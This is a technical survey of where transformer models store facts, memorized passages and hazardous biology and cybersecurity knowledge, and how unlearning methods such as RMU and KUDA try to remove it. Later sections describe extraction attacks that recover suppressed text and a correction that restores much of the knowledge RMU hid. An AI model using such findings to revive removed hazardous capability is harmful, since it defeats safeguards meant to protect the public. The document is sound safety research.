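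Attention seems to do more than copy in this account. When it extracted the right attribute, that attribute ranked first among all tokens in its output, but only about 1,000th on average in the subject's own vector. The attention weights must therefore contribute something that singles out the attribute, though this could be a general rule, such as how to read off a city, with no information about the Space Needle itself. In another test, replacing the subject's vector with a less enriched version from an earlier layer reduced successful extractions by up to 50%, so enrichment matters, but at least half of the extractions still succeeded without the later part of it.

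### Early attention in Qwen models

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), which extended ROME to many facts at once, gave an early sign that GPT-2 XL might not be typical. It reports that in GPT-J, restoring the earliest attention layers at the subject's last token had a strong effect, but severing attention made little difference to recall. The suggested explanation is that these layers combine the tokens of a name so that the model can recognize it.

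*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) studied 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. In restoration tests, early MLP layers had the strongest effects in GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-1B. Early attention layers had especially strong effects in Qwen-2.5-1.5B and a DeepSeek model built on it.

They then severed the layers in which the effect was most concentrated and measured how much of it disappeared:

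| Model | Severing attention | Severing MLP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

These percentages are reductions in a tracing effect, not shares of the model's facts, and the two for GPT-2 XL add up to about 100% only by coincidence. Severing MLP layers reduces the effect more than severing attention layers in every model, including the Qwen models. Choe and colleagues argue that severing understates the role of attention, because information can take another route when one attention layer is blocked.

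Choe and colleagues therefore added a knockout test, which sets the outputs of five neighbouring attention or MLP layers to zero at the subject's last token. They then counted how many of the model's top 50 tokens at that position were close in meaning to words from Wikipedia passages about the subject. In GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-1B, knocking out early MLP layers greatly reduced this count. In the Qwen and DeepSeek models, knocking out early attention layers also greatly reduced it. They conclude that these models store a substantial portion of their facts in early attention layers, and they recommend that editing methods target those layers.

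The knockout result is weak evidence for that conclusion because the facts may be intact in later MLP layers that now receive the wrong input, as in the block 15 example. In addition, the test measures whether the model produces words related to the subject, which is a looser standard than answering a question correctly.

Choe and colleagues repeated the restoration test with 100 single-token names, and the Qwen pattern remained. This is evidence against the explanation that early attention only combines the tokens of a name, because its effect should then disappear when the name has one token. They also compared the models' MLP width, number of attention heads, type of attention and vocabulary size, and none of these explained the difference. The difference doesn't follow model families neatly either. Llama-3.2-3B also relied on early attention in the knockout test, while a larger DeepSeek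 model built on Qwen gave inconsistent results. The study does show that the layers identified as important in GPT-2 may not be the important ones in a newer model.

### Unlearning through queries, keys and gates

Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AI Engram*, approached the question through unlearning itself. For each weight matrix W, they compute the part that responds to the forget set:

W_forget = W Σ_forget (Σ_forget + Σ_retain)†

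Each Σ is the sum of xxᵀ over the inputs x that the matrix receives from the forget or retain text, and † denotes a generalized inverse. If an input direction has a total squared strength of 9 in the forget text and 1 in the retain text, and doesn't mix with other directions, the formula assigns 90% of the matrix's response in that direction to the forget set. Unlearning subtracts some or all of W_forget from W, without gradient-based training.

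They applied this to Llama-3.2-1B after fine-tuning it on TOFU, with 10% of the data as the forget set. W_forget was largest, relative to the size of the original matrix, in the query and key matrices of the attention layers and the gate matrix of the MLP layers. Editing only these three types of matrix gave an overall score of 0.819 out of 1, the same as editing all the matrices. The score combines forgetting, usefulness and privacy. Editing only queries and keys gave 0.510, and editing everything except queries, keys and gates gave 0.238.

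Kwon and colleagues take this to mean that the memory is stored in the query, key and gate matrices. But in the key-value picture, these matrices help select what a layer retrieves, so changing them could stop the model from reaching a fact that is still stored in attention's value matrices or the MLP's down-projection. The scores in this comparison cannot distinguish a deleted fact from an unreachable one, because none of them measures what retraining would bring back.

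The formula is also a poor guide to where facts are stored. It uses the full weights rather than the change fine-tuning made to them, so it would produce a W_forget even for a model never trained on the fictitious authors. The run that edited every matrix also set the strength of each edit according to the relative size of W_forget. If the other runs did the same, the matrices outside the favoured group received weaker edits, which may explain part of their low score.

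The method uses about a thirtieth of the computation of training-based unlearning, but the best training-based methods scored 0.94 to 0.95. The result shows that updating queries, keys and gates is an efficient way to suppress TOFU answers.

### What theory allows

*Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) proves that a single transformer block can store facts in either its MLP layer or its attention layer and recall every one correctly. The facts pair each of S subjects with each of R relations, which gives S × R facts such as (France, capital) → Paris. Each prompt contains one subject and one relation among irrelevant tokens, and the block must output the corresponding answer.

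When the MLP layer holds the facts, attention finds the two relevant tokens, such as "France" and "capital", and adds their vectors. The MLP layer then maps each possible sum to its answer. When attention holds the facts, its value and output matrices map "France" to all the answers about France, such as "Paris" and "euro", and map "capital" to every capital city. "Paris" receives a contribution from both tokens, while every other answer receives at most one.

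A d × d matrix can store roughly d² associations, up to logarithmic factors, if its keys are random vectors and some interference between them is tolerated. Keys that don't overlap at all would limit it to d. An MLP layer can likewise store a number of facts roughly proportional to its number of weights. The attention arrangement also requires vectors with about as many dimensions as there are relations or possible answers to one relation, whichever is larger. This is much harder for birthplaces than for continents, because there are far more possible answers.

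Nichani and colleagues also trained small transformers on 1,024 random facts. Accuracy stayed near 100% when they replaced MLP weights with attention weights, as long as attention had enough weights to find the relevant tokens. Capacity grew in proportion to the total number of weights, which suggests that a model can store facts in both kinds of layer at once. If attention makes up a third of the weights and stores facts as efficiently as the MLP layers, it could hold up to about a third of a model's facts. They leave open how much of that capacity larger models use after training.

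Later work focused on MLP layers. In *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025), Dugan, Garcia and colleagues designed layers that store the same facts with 5 to 150 times fewer weights than Nichani and colleagues' MLP design. They found a trade-off between how many facts such a layer stores and how easily the rest of a transformer can use them. Garcia and colleagues proved that an MLP layer can store F random facts with a number of weights proportional to F log F, which is the best possible rate.

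Garcia and colleagues also trained an MLP layer to store which author wrote which book, froze it and trained a one-layer transformer around it. They could then update the facts by swapping in a different MLP layer, with no further training. When they changed 10% of the facts, this method scored 0.999 on a measure of editing quality, while the best conventional editing method scored 0.550. The swap worked so cleanly because the researchers had decided in advance where the facts would be, whereas an ordinary pretrained model has no such layer for a developer to replace.

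*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) proves that neither attention nor MLP layers need to hold the facts. In its construction, each subject's embedding combines codes for all its attributes, and a small MLP layer or a set of attention heads only selects the code for the requested attribute. For N subjects and R relations, the embeddings need a length proportional to R log N. Because every subject has its own embedding, the embeddings together take up about as much space as the MLP weights would have if they stored the facts.

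They tested the idea by freezing parts of small models. A model with trainable embeddings learned all the facts for 4,096 subjects and 16 relations using vectors of 128 numbers. With the embeddings frozen at random values, it needed vectors of 512 numbers, because its other weights had to hold the facts. In a second experiment, they froze the trained MLP layer, invented new facts and wrote them into the embeddings. The model answered a substantial share of the new questions correctly without retraining, so the MLP layer must have learned a general way to select attributes. Unlearning that changed only this layer would damage the selection but leave every fact in the embeddings.

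Training cannot put new facts in frozen weights, so freezing gives firm evidence about where those facts are stored. But the same kind of fact ended up in different places depending on which weights the researchers froze, so the experiments show where a model can store facts and are less informative about where ordinary training puts them. The same limitation applies to Deeb and Roger's birthday experiment.

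Ravfogel and colleagues found that when the vectors were too short to hold everything, most errors gave another attribute of the right subject, such as an occupation instead of a birthplace. In one comparison at similar accuracy, such errors made up 84% of all errors with trainable embeddings and 39% with frozen ones. Errors might therefore help test how ordinary models store facts, but Ravfogel and colleagues leave trying this in pretrained models to future work.

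### How deep are the facts?

Large models cannot rely on input embeddings alone, because most names consist of several tokens. Some layers must combine those tokens before the model can look up anything that depends on the full name. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that the structure they describe may appear in intermediate layers instead.

Researchers trained probes on five pretrained models to predict a subject's attributes from the vector at its last token. Accuracy was usually highest 50–80% of the way through the model. On T-REx, a collection of facts from Wikipedia and Wikidata, the best probes ranked the right answer first for 53–55% of facts, compared with 14–18% for always guessing the most common answer. Accuracy peaked about 75% of the way through all three models tested on T-REx.

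Other methods point to earlier layers. In GPT-2 XL, the restoration effect at the subject's last token peaks at block 15 of 48 (31% of the way through), and ROME's edits generalize best at block 18 (38%). In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the attention effect is concentrated in the fourth of 28 layers. Guo and colleagues' sports probes also improved most in the first quarter of Llama-3-8B.

These results are compatible, because a fact can enter the residual stream well before a probe decodes it most accurately. The probes of Ravfogel and colleagues also test for the answer in the form that the output matrix uses, which may develop later than the information itself. The layers where accuracy first rises are therefore a better guide to fact lookup than the layer where it peaks, but an imperfect one, since an early rise can reflect clues in the name, such as a surname that suggests a nationality.

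In GPT-2 and most of the Llama models tested, MLP layers in roughly the first half of the network are the best-supported location for facts that a cue retrieves. Several imperfect methods agree on this, but no experiment has located the stored facts directly. In Qwen models, the evidence doesn't rule out storage in early attention layers, so an unlearning method that updates only MLP layers could leave some of the facts untouched.

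## Where is text held that a model has memorized word for word?

Language models can recite some of their training text exactly. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) note in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* that commercial models reproduce much of the first Harry Potter novel when given its opening words. Different studies have traced this ability to early attention layers, late attention layers and MLP layers. They disagree partly because they count different things as memorized.

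### What counts as memorized

The usual test gives a model the first k tokens of a training passage and lets it continue by greedy decoding, always taking the most probable next token. The passage counts as memorized if the next k tokens match the original exactly. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) uses this test with k set to 16, 32 and 50. In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) set k to 50 and found that GPT-Neo 125M, a small open model with 12 layers, had memorized 442 of 13,450 passages.

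This test is strict, because one wrong token fails the whole passage. Suppose a model predicts each token correctly with probability 0.98, given the correct text so far, and that errors are independent. It then recites 32 tokens without a mistake 52% of the time (0.98³²). If unlearning lowers the probability to 0.90, exact recitation falls to 3%, although the model still gets nine tokens in ten right.

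Tiny numerical differences can change whether a model reproduces a passage. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) took passages from a published list of text memorized by Pythia, a family of open models with public training data. They could not get the models to reproduce 10–20% of these passages, and suspect small differences in hardware and software were the cause. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) measure memorization by degree, prompting the model with many excerpts from a passage and recording the longest correct continuation.

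Memorized passages also differ in how much the model has to store. A common classification, by Prashanth and colleagues, divides them into three types. Recited text appears more than five times in the training data. Reconstructed text follows a pattern that the model can continue, such as a numbered list. Recollected text appears five times or fewer and follows no such pattern.

Huang and colleagues doubt that models memorize arbitrary text after a single exposure. They examined rare passages that Pythia-6.9B could recite, and all were templates, variants of more common text, or sequences with a predictable structure. When they inserted new passages into the training data once each, the model recited at most about 12 tokens of them on average.

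### Why a paragraph is not stored like one fact

A model can recall that the Space Needle is in Seattle with one lookup, but reciting 50 tokens of memorized text takes 50 predictions, each with a longer context than the last. Many of those predictions don't require stored text, because any competent language model can close a bracket or finish a common phrase.

Huang and colleagues separated the two kinds of prediction by training two copies of the same small Pythia model on nearly identical data, with a set of new passages shown to only one copy. The other copy still predicted about 25% of the tokens that the first had memorized.

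They also tested how recitation depends on the prompt. They replaced the residual stream at one prompt token and layer at a time with its value from unrelated text. This changed only some of the memorized tokens, and the share that depended on the prompt fell as the recitation continued. Many tokens instead depended on nearby text, such as the verb before an object.

Finally, they copied activations from the model that had memorized the passages into the one that had not. Copying at a single layer could produce the next one or two memorized tokens, but almost never four. This suggests that no single vector contains the whole passage the way one value vector might encode "Seattle".

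The cue is also less specific than a name. Pythia-6.9B still completed the opening sentence of the first Harry Potter novel when the researchers changed "Mr and Mrs Dursley" to "The Dursley family". Training a model not to respond to one exact prompt may therefore leave many other prompts that still produce the text.

### The evidence for early layers

Stoehr and colleagues compared 50 memorized passages with 50 others in GPT-Neo 125M. For each passage, they computed the gradient of the loss on the second half with respect to each weight. The gradients for memorized text were smaller overall, because the model already predicted it well, but they were concentrated in the lower layers. This was true of both attention and MLP layers.

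They then computed gradients for an unlearning objective, which raises the loss on a memorized passage while keeping the model's output on other text unchanged. The value matrix of attention head 2 in layer 1 (both numbered from zero) stood out. This head attends mostly to rare tokens, and its attention had a correlation of −0.97 with how common a token was. In one passage, replacing the word "email", about 20 tokens before the end of the prompt, shortened the correct continuation by 45 tokens.

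Stoehr and colleagues suggest that the model may use a passage's rare words as a signature for looking it up. If so, the head helps to form that signature, and the text itself could be stored in other layers.

In one unlearning experiment, changing only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients suppressed memorized passages at least as well as changing all the weights, and it affected other text less. Changing a random 0.1% did not work. This doesn't settle where the passages are held, because this gradient score, like others, may select weights that help the model retrieve the text without storing it.

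Eichin and colleagues looked for the layers in which training writes the memory. A small training step changes the loss on a passage by approximately

change in loss = −(gradient of the passage's loss) · (amount subtracted from the weights)

The estimated effect of a training step on the model's prediction of a passage is a sum over the model's layers. Splitting it by layer shows where the step helped. Researchers estimated the effect of training on each passage at many points during the original training of Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights. For memorized passages, this training helped prediction most in the lower layers, and more in MLP layers than in attention layers.

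They then set the most influential weights to zero. In Pythia-1B, zeroing about 0.002% of the weights outside the embeddings stopped the model from reciting the test passages exactly, with little effect on the loss for other text. Most of these weights were in attention layers, which seems to conflict with the larger training effect in MLP layers. One possible reason is that they ranked weights by total influence over all 64 memorized passages, which favours weights used to recite every passage over weights that encode only one.

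A test on single heads fits this explanation. Zeroing head 0 in layer 0 of Pythia-1B left only 6 of the 64 passages extractable. One head in the first layer is unlikely to contain 58 passages, so it probably supplies something the model uses to recall all of them. Zeroing it also raised the loss on other text by about 0.25, which lowers the typical probability of the right token by 22%. No single head tested had the same effect in models with 1.4 billion weights or more.

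### Tests of attention against MLP layers

Freezing weights during training gives firmer evidence, as it did for facts. Huang and colleagues trained three copies of Pythia-160M, updating only the MLP weights in one, only the attention weights in another, and all weights in the third. MLP layers contain 35% of the model's weights and attention layers 17%.

When a new passage appeared once every 50,000 training examples, neither the MLP layers nor the attention layers could memorize it alone. When it appeared once every 10,000, the copy with frozen attention memorized an average of 40 tokens, about 80% as many as the fully trainable copy. Huang and colleagues conclude that MLP layers are necessary for memorization, while attention can mostly reuse what it learned from ordinary text.

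The comparison somewhat favours MLP layers, because they had twice as many trainable weights. As with facts, freezing weights shows where a model can store a passage, but not where ordinary training stores it.

They also tested how much of a layer's work the other copy, which had never seen the passages, could do with its own weights. They gave one of its layers the input from the model that had memorized them, and compared this with copying over the layer's finished output:

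share of work reused = (p_input − p_neither) / (p_output − p_neither)

Here p is how often the model produces the right memorized token. If p is 10% with neither the input nor the output copied, 30% with the input copied and 50% with the output copied, the share is 50%. Most attention and MLP layers had a share above 50%. The share was about 30% for the MLP layers in blocks 1 and 3 and the attention layers in blocks 1 and 4, so these layers probably store some of the memorized text. This supports the case for early layers, but not for MLP layers alone.

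Nguyen and colleagues swapped weights between two stages of training. They used models with one attention layer followed by an MLP, and trained them on random 100-bit strings, which have no grammar or meaning to help with prediction. After 40,000 steps, they replaced all the strings with new ones and trained for another 40,000. By the end, the models had forgotten the first set.

They then put the old MLP weights back and kept the new attention weights. Without retraining, the combined model predicted the first set of strings better than chance. The old MLP weights must therefore have held information about those strings, in a form that attention weights trained on different strings could still use.

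A simple classifier could identify which of 1,000 new strings a model was reading with more than 80% accuracy from the attention output, but less than 50% from the MLP output. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that attention learns a general way to identify a string, and the MLP stores what comes next. This resembles the key-value account of facts, except that the key is a context instead of a name. But they ran the swap only in one-layer models, so it cannot show at what depth a large language model stores text.

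### The evidence for late layers

Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025) reached a different conclusion in *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*. They disabled one attention layer at a time by making each token attend only to itself, so the layer still added to the residual stream but moved no information between positions. They tested six GPT-Neo and Pythia models with 1.3 to 12 billion weights.

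In GPT-Neo-1.3B, disabling attention in a single block in the last quarter of the model greatly reduced recitation and hardly affected scores on general benchmarks. Disabling it in early blocks also stopped recitation, but the model then produced incoherent text. Menta and colleagues conclude that attention in the deeper blocks is primarily responsible for memorization. The effect was weaker in larger models.

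This is better evidence about where recitation can be disrupted than about where the text is stored. Early attention might matter just as much to recitation, but the test cannot separate that role from its importance to everything else the model does. Changes to late layers also have fewer remaining layers in which to grow, so they can alter a few tokens without changing the general sense. A few wrong tokens are enough to fail an exact-match test. Menta and colleagues did not test MLP layers or try other ways of extracting the text.

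### Guessed and recalled text

Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025), in *Guess or Recall?*, argue that the studies of early and late layers examined different types of memorization. They recorded the attention weights of three Pythia models processing memorized and ordinary passages, then trained small image-recognition networks to sort these attention patterns into types. If two types involve different attention mechanisms, a network should be able to tell them apart.

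The networks often confused the types in the classification by Prashanth and colleagues. Their lowest score on any type was 64.7% on F1, a measure of accuracy that penalizes both misses and false alarms. They scored at least 89.0% on every type with a simpler scheme, which divides text into ordinary, guessed and recalled. Guessed text is memorized text whose continuation is largely determined by the prompt, and recalled text is all other memorized text. This scheme does not depend on how often a passage appeared in training.

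Guessed text depended most on attention in the lower layers, peaking at layer 6 of 36 in Pythia-12B. Attention patterns there often linked repeated phrases. Recalled text depended most on the top layers, where tokens attended to the few tokens just before them. Ordinary text depended more on the middle layers.

Dentan and colleagues found that 54% of the passages in Stoehr and colleagues' dataset were computer code, which has a rigid syntax. They suggest that the early attention head in that study mainly helps with guessing. If so, Menta and colleagues' results would reflect recalled text, because disabling attention near the top of the model disrupts recall without much harm to ordinary text.

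This explains part of the conflict, but later evidence doesn't fit it neatly. Eichin and colleagues excluded code and text with repeated phrases, and still found that training wrote memorized passages mainly into the lower layers. Some of their passages may still have been easy to guess. Or lower layers may store much of the text, and upper layers turn it into exact words. The two studies would then be compatible, since one measured changes to weights during training and the other measured attention during recitation.

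*A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) compares noisy and clean versions of a model and finds that MLP activations for memorized text are more stable than those for other text in early layers, but less stable in later ones. The paper interprets this to mean that the information is strong in early layers, but that decoding it requires more specific information.

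### Separating memorization by curvature

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, looked for directions within weight matrices instead of whole layers. Curvature measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in some direction. A direction that only one memorized passage uses has high curvature for that passage and almost none for the rest, so it looks flat when averaged over a large sample. For example, if its curvature is 50 for one passage in 1,000 and zero for the others, the average is 0.05. A direction that helps with grammar might have a curvature of 1 for every passage, which gives an average of 1.

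To find them, Merullo and colleagues collected the inputs to each MLP matrix W, and the gradients at its output, over about 20 million tokens. They used the main directions of variation in the inputs (vⱼ) and in the gradients (uᵢ) to write the matrix as a sum:

W = Σ Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ

The estimated curvature of each term is λᵢμⱼ, where λᵢ and μⱼ measure the strength of its two directions. In OLMo-2 7B, an open language model, deleting all but the highest-curvature terms suppressed a chosen set of memorized passages about as well as BalancedSubnet, a recent unlearning method that needs examples of the text to remove. The deletion also suppressed far more of the memorized passages that neither method had used as examples than BalancedSubnet did.

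This edit reduces recitation in general but can't single out one book. It also made the model worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts, while logical reasoning and answering questions from a supplied text held up. Recitation, factual recall and arithmetic therefore seem to share some narrowly used parts of the MLP layers, although this doesn't mean they are stored in the same way.

### What this means for removing text

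Chang, Thomason and Jia (2024) tested whether localization methods can find memorized text, using two benchmarks described in *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025). In the first, they planted new text in a known set of weights and checked whether each method found those weights. The methods could find relevant neurons. In the second, they deleted the neurons the methods selected for text memorized during ordinary training, but this often damaged other memorized passages too. Planted text is easier to locate because the experimenter has confined it to a few weights, which ordinary training may not do.

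Huang and colleagues tested whether suppressed text could still be extracted. They applied three unlearning methods to GPT-Neo 125M, each aimed at a 50-token continuation that the model had memorized. They then tried about 1,000 variants of each prompt, with a different start or end point or with a word replaced by a similar one. The table gives the average number of tokens that the model still recited correctly:

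| Unlearning method | Original prompt | Different start or end | Similar word substituted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning all weights | 19 | 35 | 31 |
| Fine-tuning the 0.1% with the largest gradients | 23 | 36 | 34 |
| Deleting 0.1% of neurons | 4 | 14 | 11 |

With a different start or end, the recovered share is 52% for fine-tuning all weights and 48% for fine-tuning the selected ones. These figures probably overstate what the attack recovered, because Huang and colleagues scored only the best of many prompts, some of which contained part of the continuation. The difference between the two methods is far smaller than the variation among passages, so targeting a few weights did not make the text noticeably harder to extract. Deleting neurons was more effective against the attack, but it often made the model repeat itself or produce other poor text.

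These were extraction attacks, not relearning attacks. A relearning test would especially need held-out passages, because models can get better at memorizing in general. Nguyen and colleagues found that a model learned a completely new set of random strings faster if it had already memorized another set.

Preventing exact recitation may be enough for a copyright holder. Filtering the output could also help, although a filter for exact matches would miss close variants. A developer who wants to remove the text from the weights has no well-supported set of layers to target. The best evidence supports changing early MLP layers, and probably early attention as well, but the stored text overlaps with general language ability. Disabling late attention can interrupt recitation but leaves any text stored in MLP layers untouched.

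Evidence about recitation may not apply to facts or skills. Dankers and Titov (2024), in *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, found that the location of memorized training examples varied even among 12 text-classification tasks. A model that no longer recites a dangerous instruction word for word may also still paraphrase it, which is just as dangerous. In Menta and colleagues' experiments, disabling a late attention layer sharply reduced recitation, but the models still answered school science questions almost as well as before.

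## Which parts of the model hold hazardous knowledge?

Researchers know much more about where they can suppress hazardous knowledge than about where a model stores it. Most successful methods change MLP layers in roughly the first third of the model. This matches the usual account of how models retrieve facts from a cue, and several papers use that account to explain why these methods work. The evidence for this explanation is thin, partly because few experiments have tried changing other parts of the model.

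### Why a hazardous domain is not a list of facts

A fact such as the Space Needle's location has a cue and an answer. Hazardous biology includes such facts, but also laboratory procedures and a lot of ordinary science. Li and colleagues based their biology questions on the stages of developing a weapon, from planning to building and testing. Some of their cybersecurity questions require a model to interpret code or the structure of a file, which takes general programming skill. This broader knowledge has no single stored answer for an editing method to overwrite.

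The boundary of the domain is also hard to define. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark of whether models refuse risky biology requests, notes that only a tiny fraction of tens of millions of biomedical articles concerns methods that could lead to catastrophe. Safeguards that leave useful science alone are difficult to build without a clear definition of that fraction. Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure the benefit would justify the damage to general ability.

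The overlap shows up in their results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge in 57 subjects. After they applied RMU to Zephyr-7B, an open model with 32 layers, its overall score fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. But its virology score fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, which is about chance, and its computer security score fell from 65% to 45%. Its college biology score fell by only five points.

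The same thing can happen with harmless subjects. Unlearning law with RMU reduced accuracy on law questions from 56.7% to 27.8%, but it also reduced accuracy on jurisprudence, which the researchers wanted to keep, from 71.3% to 37.0%. Perhaps the model stores the two subjects in the same weights, or perhaps it stores them separately and RMU disrupts how it processes any text that resembles the forget set.

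### How RMU works

RMU was the first widely used method for removing hazardous knowledge. Its loss combines the push towards a random direction on forget-set text with a penalty for changes on retain-set text:

loss = ‖a_f − c·u‖² + α · ‖a_r − a_r,orig‖²

Here a_f and a_r are the vectors after one chosen layer for tokens of forget-set and retain-set text, and a_r,orig is the original model's vector for the same retain-set token. The vector u is a random unit vector that stays fixed during training. The number c sets the length of the target vector, and α again weights the retain set. Both terms are averages over tokens.

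For Zephyr-7B, Li and colleagues set c to 6.5 and α to 1,200. If the activations are initially much shorter than 6.5, the forget term starts at about 6.5², or 42. An average squared shift of 0.035 on retain-set text would then add as much to the loss (1,200 × 0.035 = 42). Training therefore favours changes that shift activations a lot on hazardous text and very little on ordinary text.

The direction u is random, so it has nothing to do with biology or hacking. An earlier version of the method, called CUT, pushed activations in a direction meant to represent a novice's knowledge. Li and colleagues dropped that direction after further tests showed that CUT worked because it made the vectors longer, not because of where they pointed. They suggest that later layers struggle to process such long vectors.

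RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on WMDP from 63.7% to 31.2% in biology and from 44.0% to 28.2% in cybersecurity. On the larger Yi-34B, it lowered biology accuracy from 75.3% to 30.7% and MMLU accuracy by two points.

Li and colleagues searched for the best layer for unlearning and chose layer 7 for Zephyr-7B and Mixtral-8x7B, and layer 15 for Yi-34B. The search did not measure where the knowledge is stored. They found that updating only the MLPs in the chosen layer and the two before it was enough, which saves memory.

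Later papers have often kept these settings. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) trains the MLP down-projections in layers 5 to 7. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) creates its unlearning target by smoothing the model's attention, but on WMDP it still updates only the MLP layers in blocks 5 to 7. This agreement mostly goes back to one search, so it provides little independent evidence about where the knowledge is. *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (2025) instead updates the MLP up-projections in layers 1 to 3 for every method it compares.

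### Does RMU remove the knowledge or disrupt its use?

Li and colleagues acknowledge that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", since it changes only three layers. The experiment mentioned earlier, from Arditi and Chughtai's 2024 research note *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, shows how far this is true. It compared the original Zephyr-7B with its RMU version on hazardous prompts. Starting at the output of layer 7, where RMU applies its loss, the RMU model's activations differed sharply from the original's and had much larger norms. The RMU model answered with gibberish.

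Cancelling most of this disturbance made the model's answers coherent again and restored about 71% of the lost accuracy in biology and 45% in cybersecurity. Given the scores above, accuracy would rise from 31% to about 54% in biology and from 28% to about 35% in cybersecurity.

Much of the biology knowledge must therefore have survived in the weights. The test does not show which weights hold it. They could be in later layers, in attention layers or in unchanged parts of the early MLP layers.

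The accuracy that did not return is harder to interpret. Arditi and Chughtai suggest that RMU repurposed neurons that used to help with hazardous topics, but their preliminary tests were inconclusive. Their correction may also have left some of the disturbance in place or removed useful information along with it. The missing 29% and 55% are therefore not estimates of how much knowledge layers 5 to 7 used to hold.

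### KUDA chooses its layers by causal tracing

In KUDA, Fang and colleagues choose layers based on evidence of where the model stores knowledge. They score each MLP layer by causal tracing and take the ten highest-scoring layers. They start near the middle of that group and move deeper until they find four consecutive layers with at least three in the top ten. In their main comparison of layers, this rule selected layers 6 to 9.

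Fang and colleagues ran the tracing once for each model, on 1,000 general factual statements, because it takes about two to three hours per model. To justify reusing the result, they also traced questions about Harry Potter and BBC news and found a similar pattern, with the strongest effects in early MLP layers. None of these datasets tests hazardous knowledge, so the scores KUDA applies to WMDP are at best evidence about ordinary facts.

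To unlearn, KUDA turns the vectors for forget-set text away from their original directions. At the last selected layer, it minimizes

forget loss = −(2/β) · ln σ(β · (1 − cos))

where cos is the cosine similarity between the new vector and the original one, β controls the strength of forgetting, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. With β = 2, the setting for Zephyr-7B, the loss is 0.69 when the vectors point the same way, 0.13 when they are at right angles and 0.02 when they are opposite. Most of the possible reduction comes from reaching a right angle. Unlike RMU, KUDA has no fixed target for hazardous text.

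A second term in the loss penalizes changes on the retain set. KUDA also filters every weight update, keeping only the parts that act on input directions retain-set text barely uses. The ROME editing method limits side effects in a similar way. But when Fang and colleagues made KUDA's filter stricter, it also blocked much of the forgetting. They attribute this to overlap between the model's representations of hazardous and ordinary text.

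The table shows accuracy in percent. "KUDA + attention" is a variant that also changes some attention weights.

| Model | Version | Biology | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | Original | 63.8 | 43.8 | 58.1 |
| | RMU | 29.2 | 27.9 | 56.9 |
| | KUDA | 29.9 | 26.8 | 57.1 |
| | KUDA + attention | 41.4 | 27.9 | 33.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | 59.6 | 41.9 | 63.3 |
| | RMU | 30.0 | 26.3 | 58.3 |
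| | KUDA | 29.2 | 25.0 | 60.6 |
| | KUDA + attention | 28.3 | 25.0 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Original | 74.2 | 45.1 | 73.0 |
| | RMU | 36.5 | 34.4 | 60.0 |
| | KUDA | 28.4 | 26.2 | 68.9 |
| | KUDA + attention | 27.5 | 25.9 | 45.8 |

On Zephyr-7B, KUDA and RMU perform about equally well, so choosing layers by tracing had no visible advantage there. KUDA did much better on Qwen3-8B, but the methods also use different losses and only KUDA has a filter, so this is not evidence that its layers were better.

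Fang and colleagues also ran KUDA on other groups of layers. Various selections from layers 4 to 9 worked well. On layers 12 to 15 and 21 to 24, KUDA did not make the model forget effectively. On layers 14 to 20, where tracing found the strongest attention effects, it gave a worse balance between forgetting and general ability.

Updating the layers with the highest MLP tracing scores, 3 to 6, removed little hazardous knowledge and badly damaged general ability. Layers 10 to 12 also had high scores, and changing them did severe damage too. A high tracing score was therefore not enough to predict where unlearning would work, much as Hase and colleagues found for editing facts. KUDA's rule avoids the earliest layers because its designers had already seen that position mattered, so in practice the method combines tracing with trial and error.

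The comparison is also limited because KUDA computes its loss at the last selected layer, so moving the update site moves the loss site too. Updating the deep layers may have failed because they hold little hazardous knowledge, or because a disturbance that late in the model has less effect.

### Tests of attention and MLP layers

The "KUDA + attention" rows come from an appendix in which Fang and colleagues tested their decision not to update attention. In the selected layers, they updated the attention value matrices as well as the MLP down-projections. This worsened both forgetting and general ability on Zephyr-7B. On the other two models, it improved forgetting slightly, but MMLU fell by a further 9 points on Llama-3.1-8B and 23 on Qwen3-8B.

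They conclude that attention mainly gathers context, and that changing it lets training take a shortcut by altering the context instead of the stored associations. This is plausible, but the test only adds attention to MLP updates and never changes attention alone. It also keeps the other settings, which were chosen for MLP updates. If the attention updates had no equivalent of KUDA's filter, that alone could explain much of the damage. The result is good evidence that changing attention this way damages the model, but it only weakly supports the claim that attention holds no hazardous knowledge.

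*MAAT* (2026) found a similar tradeoff when removing knowledge that the experimenters had trained into Llama-3.2-3B. Pruning both attention and MLP layers strongly suppressed the unwanted knowledge but severely damaged what the model was supposed to keep. This was not a WMDP test, so it provides little evidence about hazardous domains.

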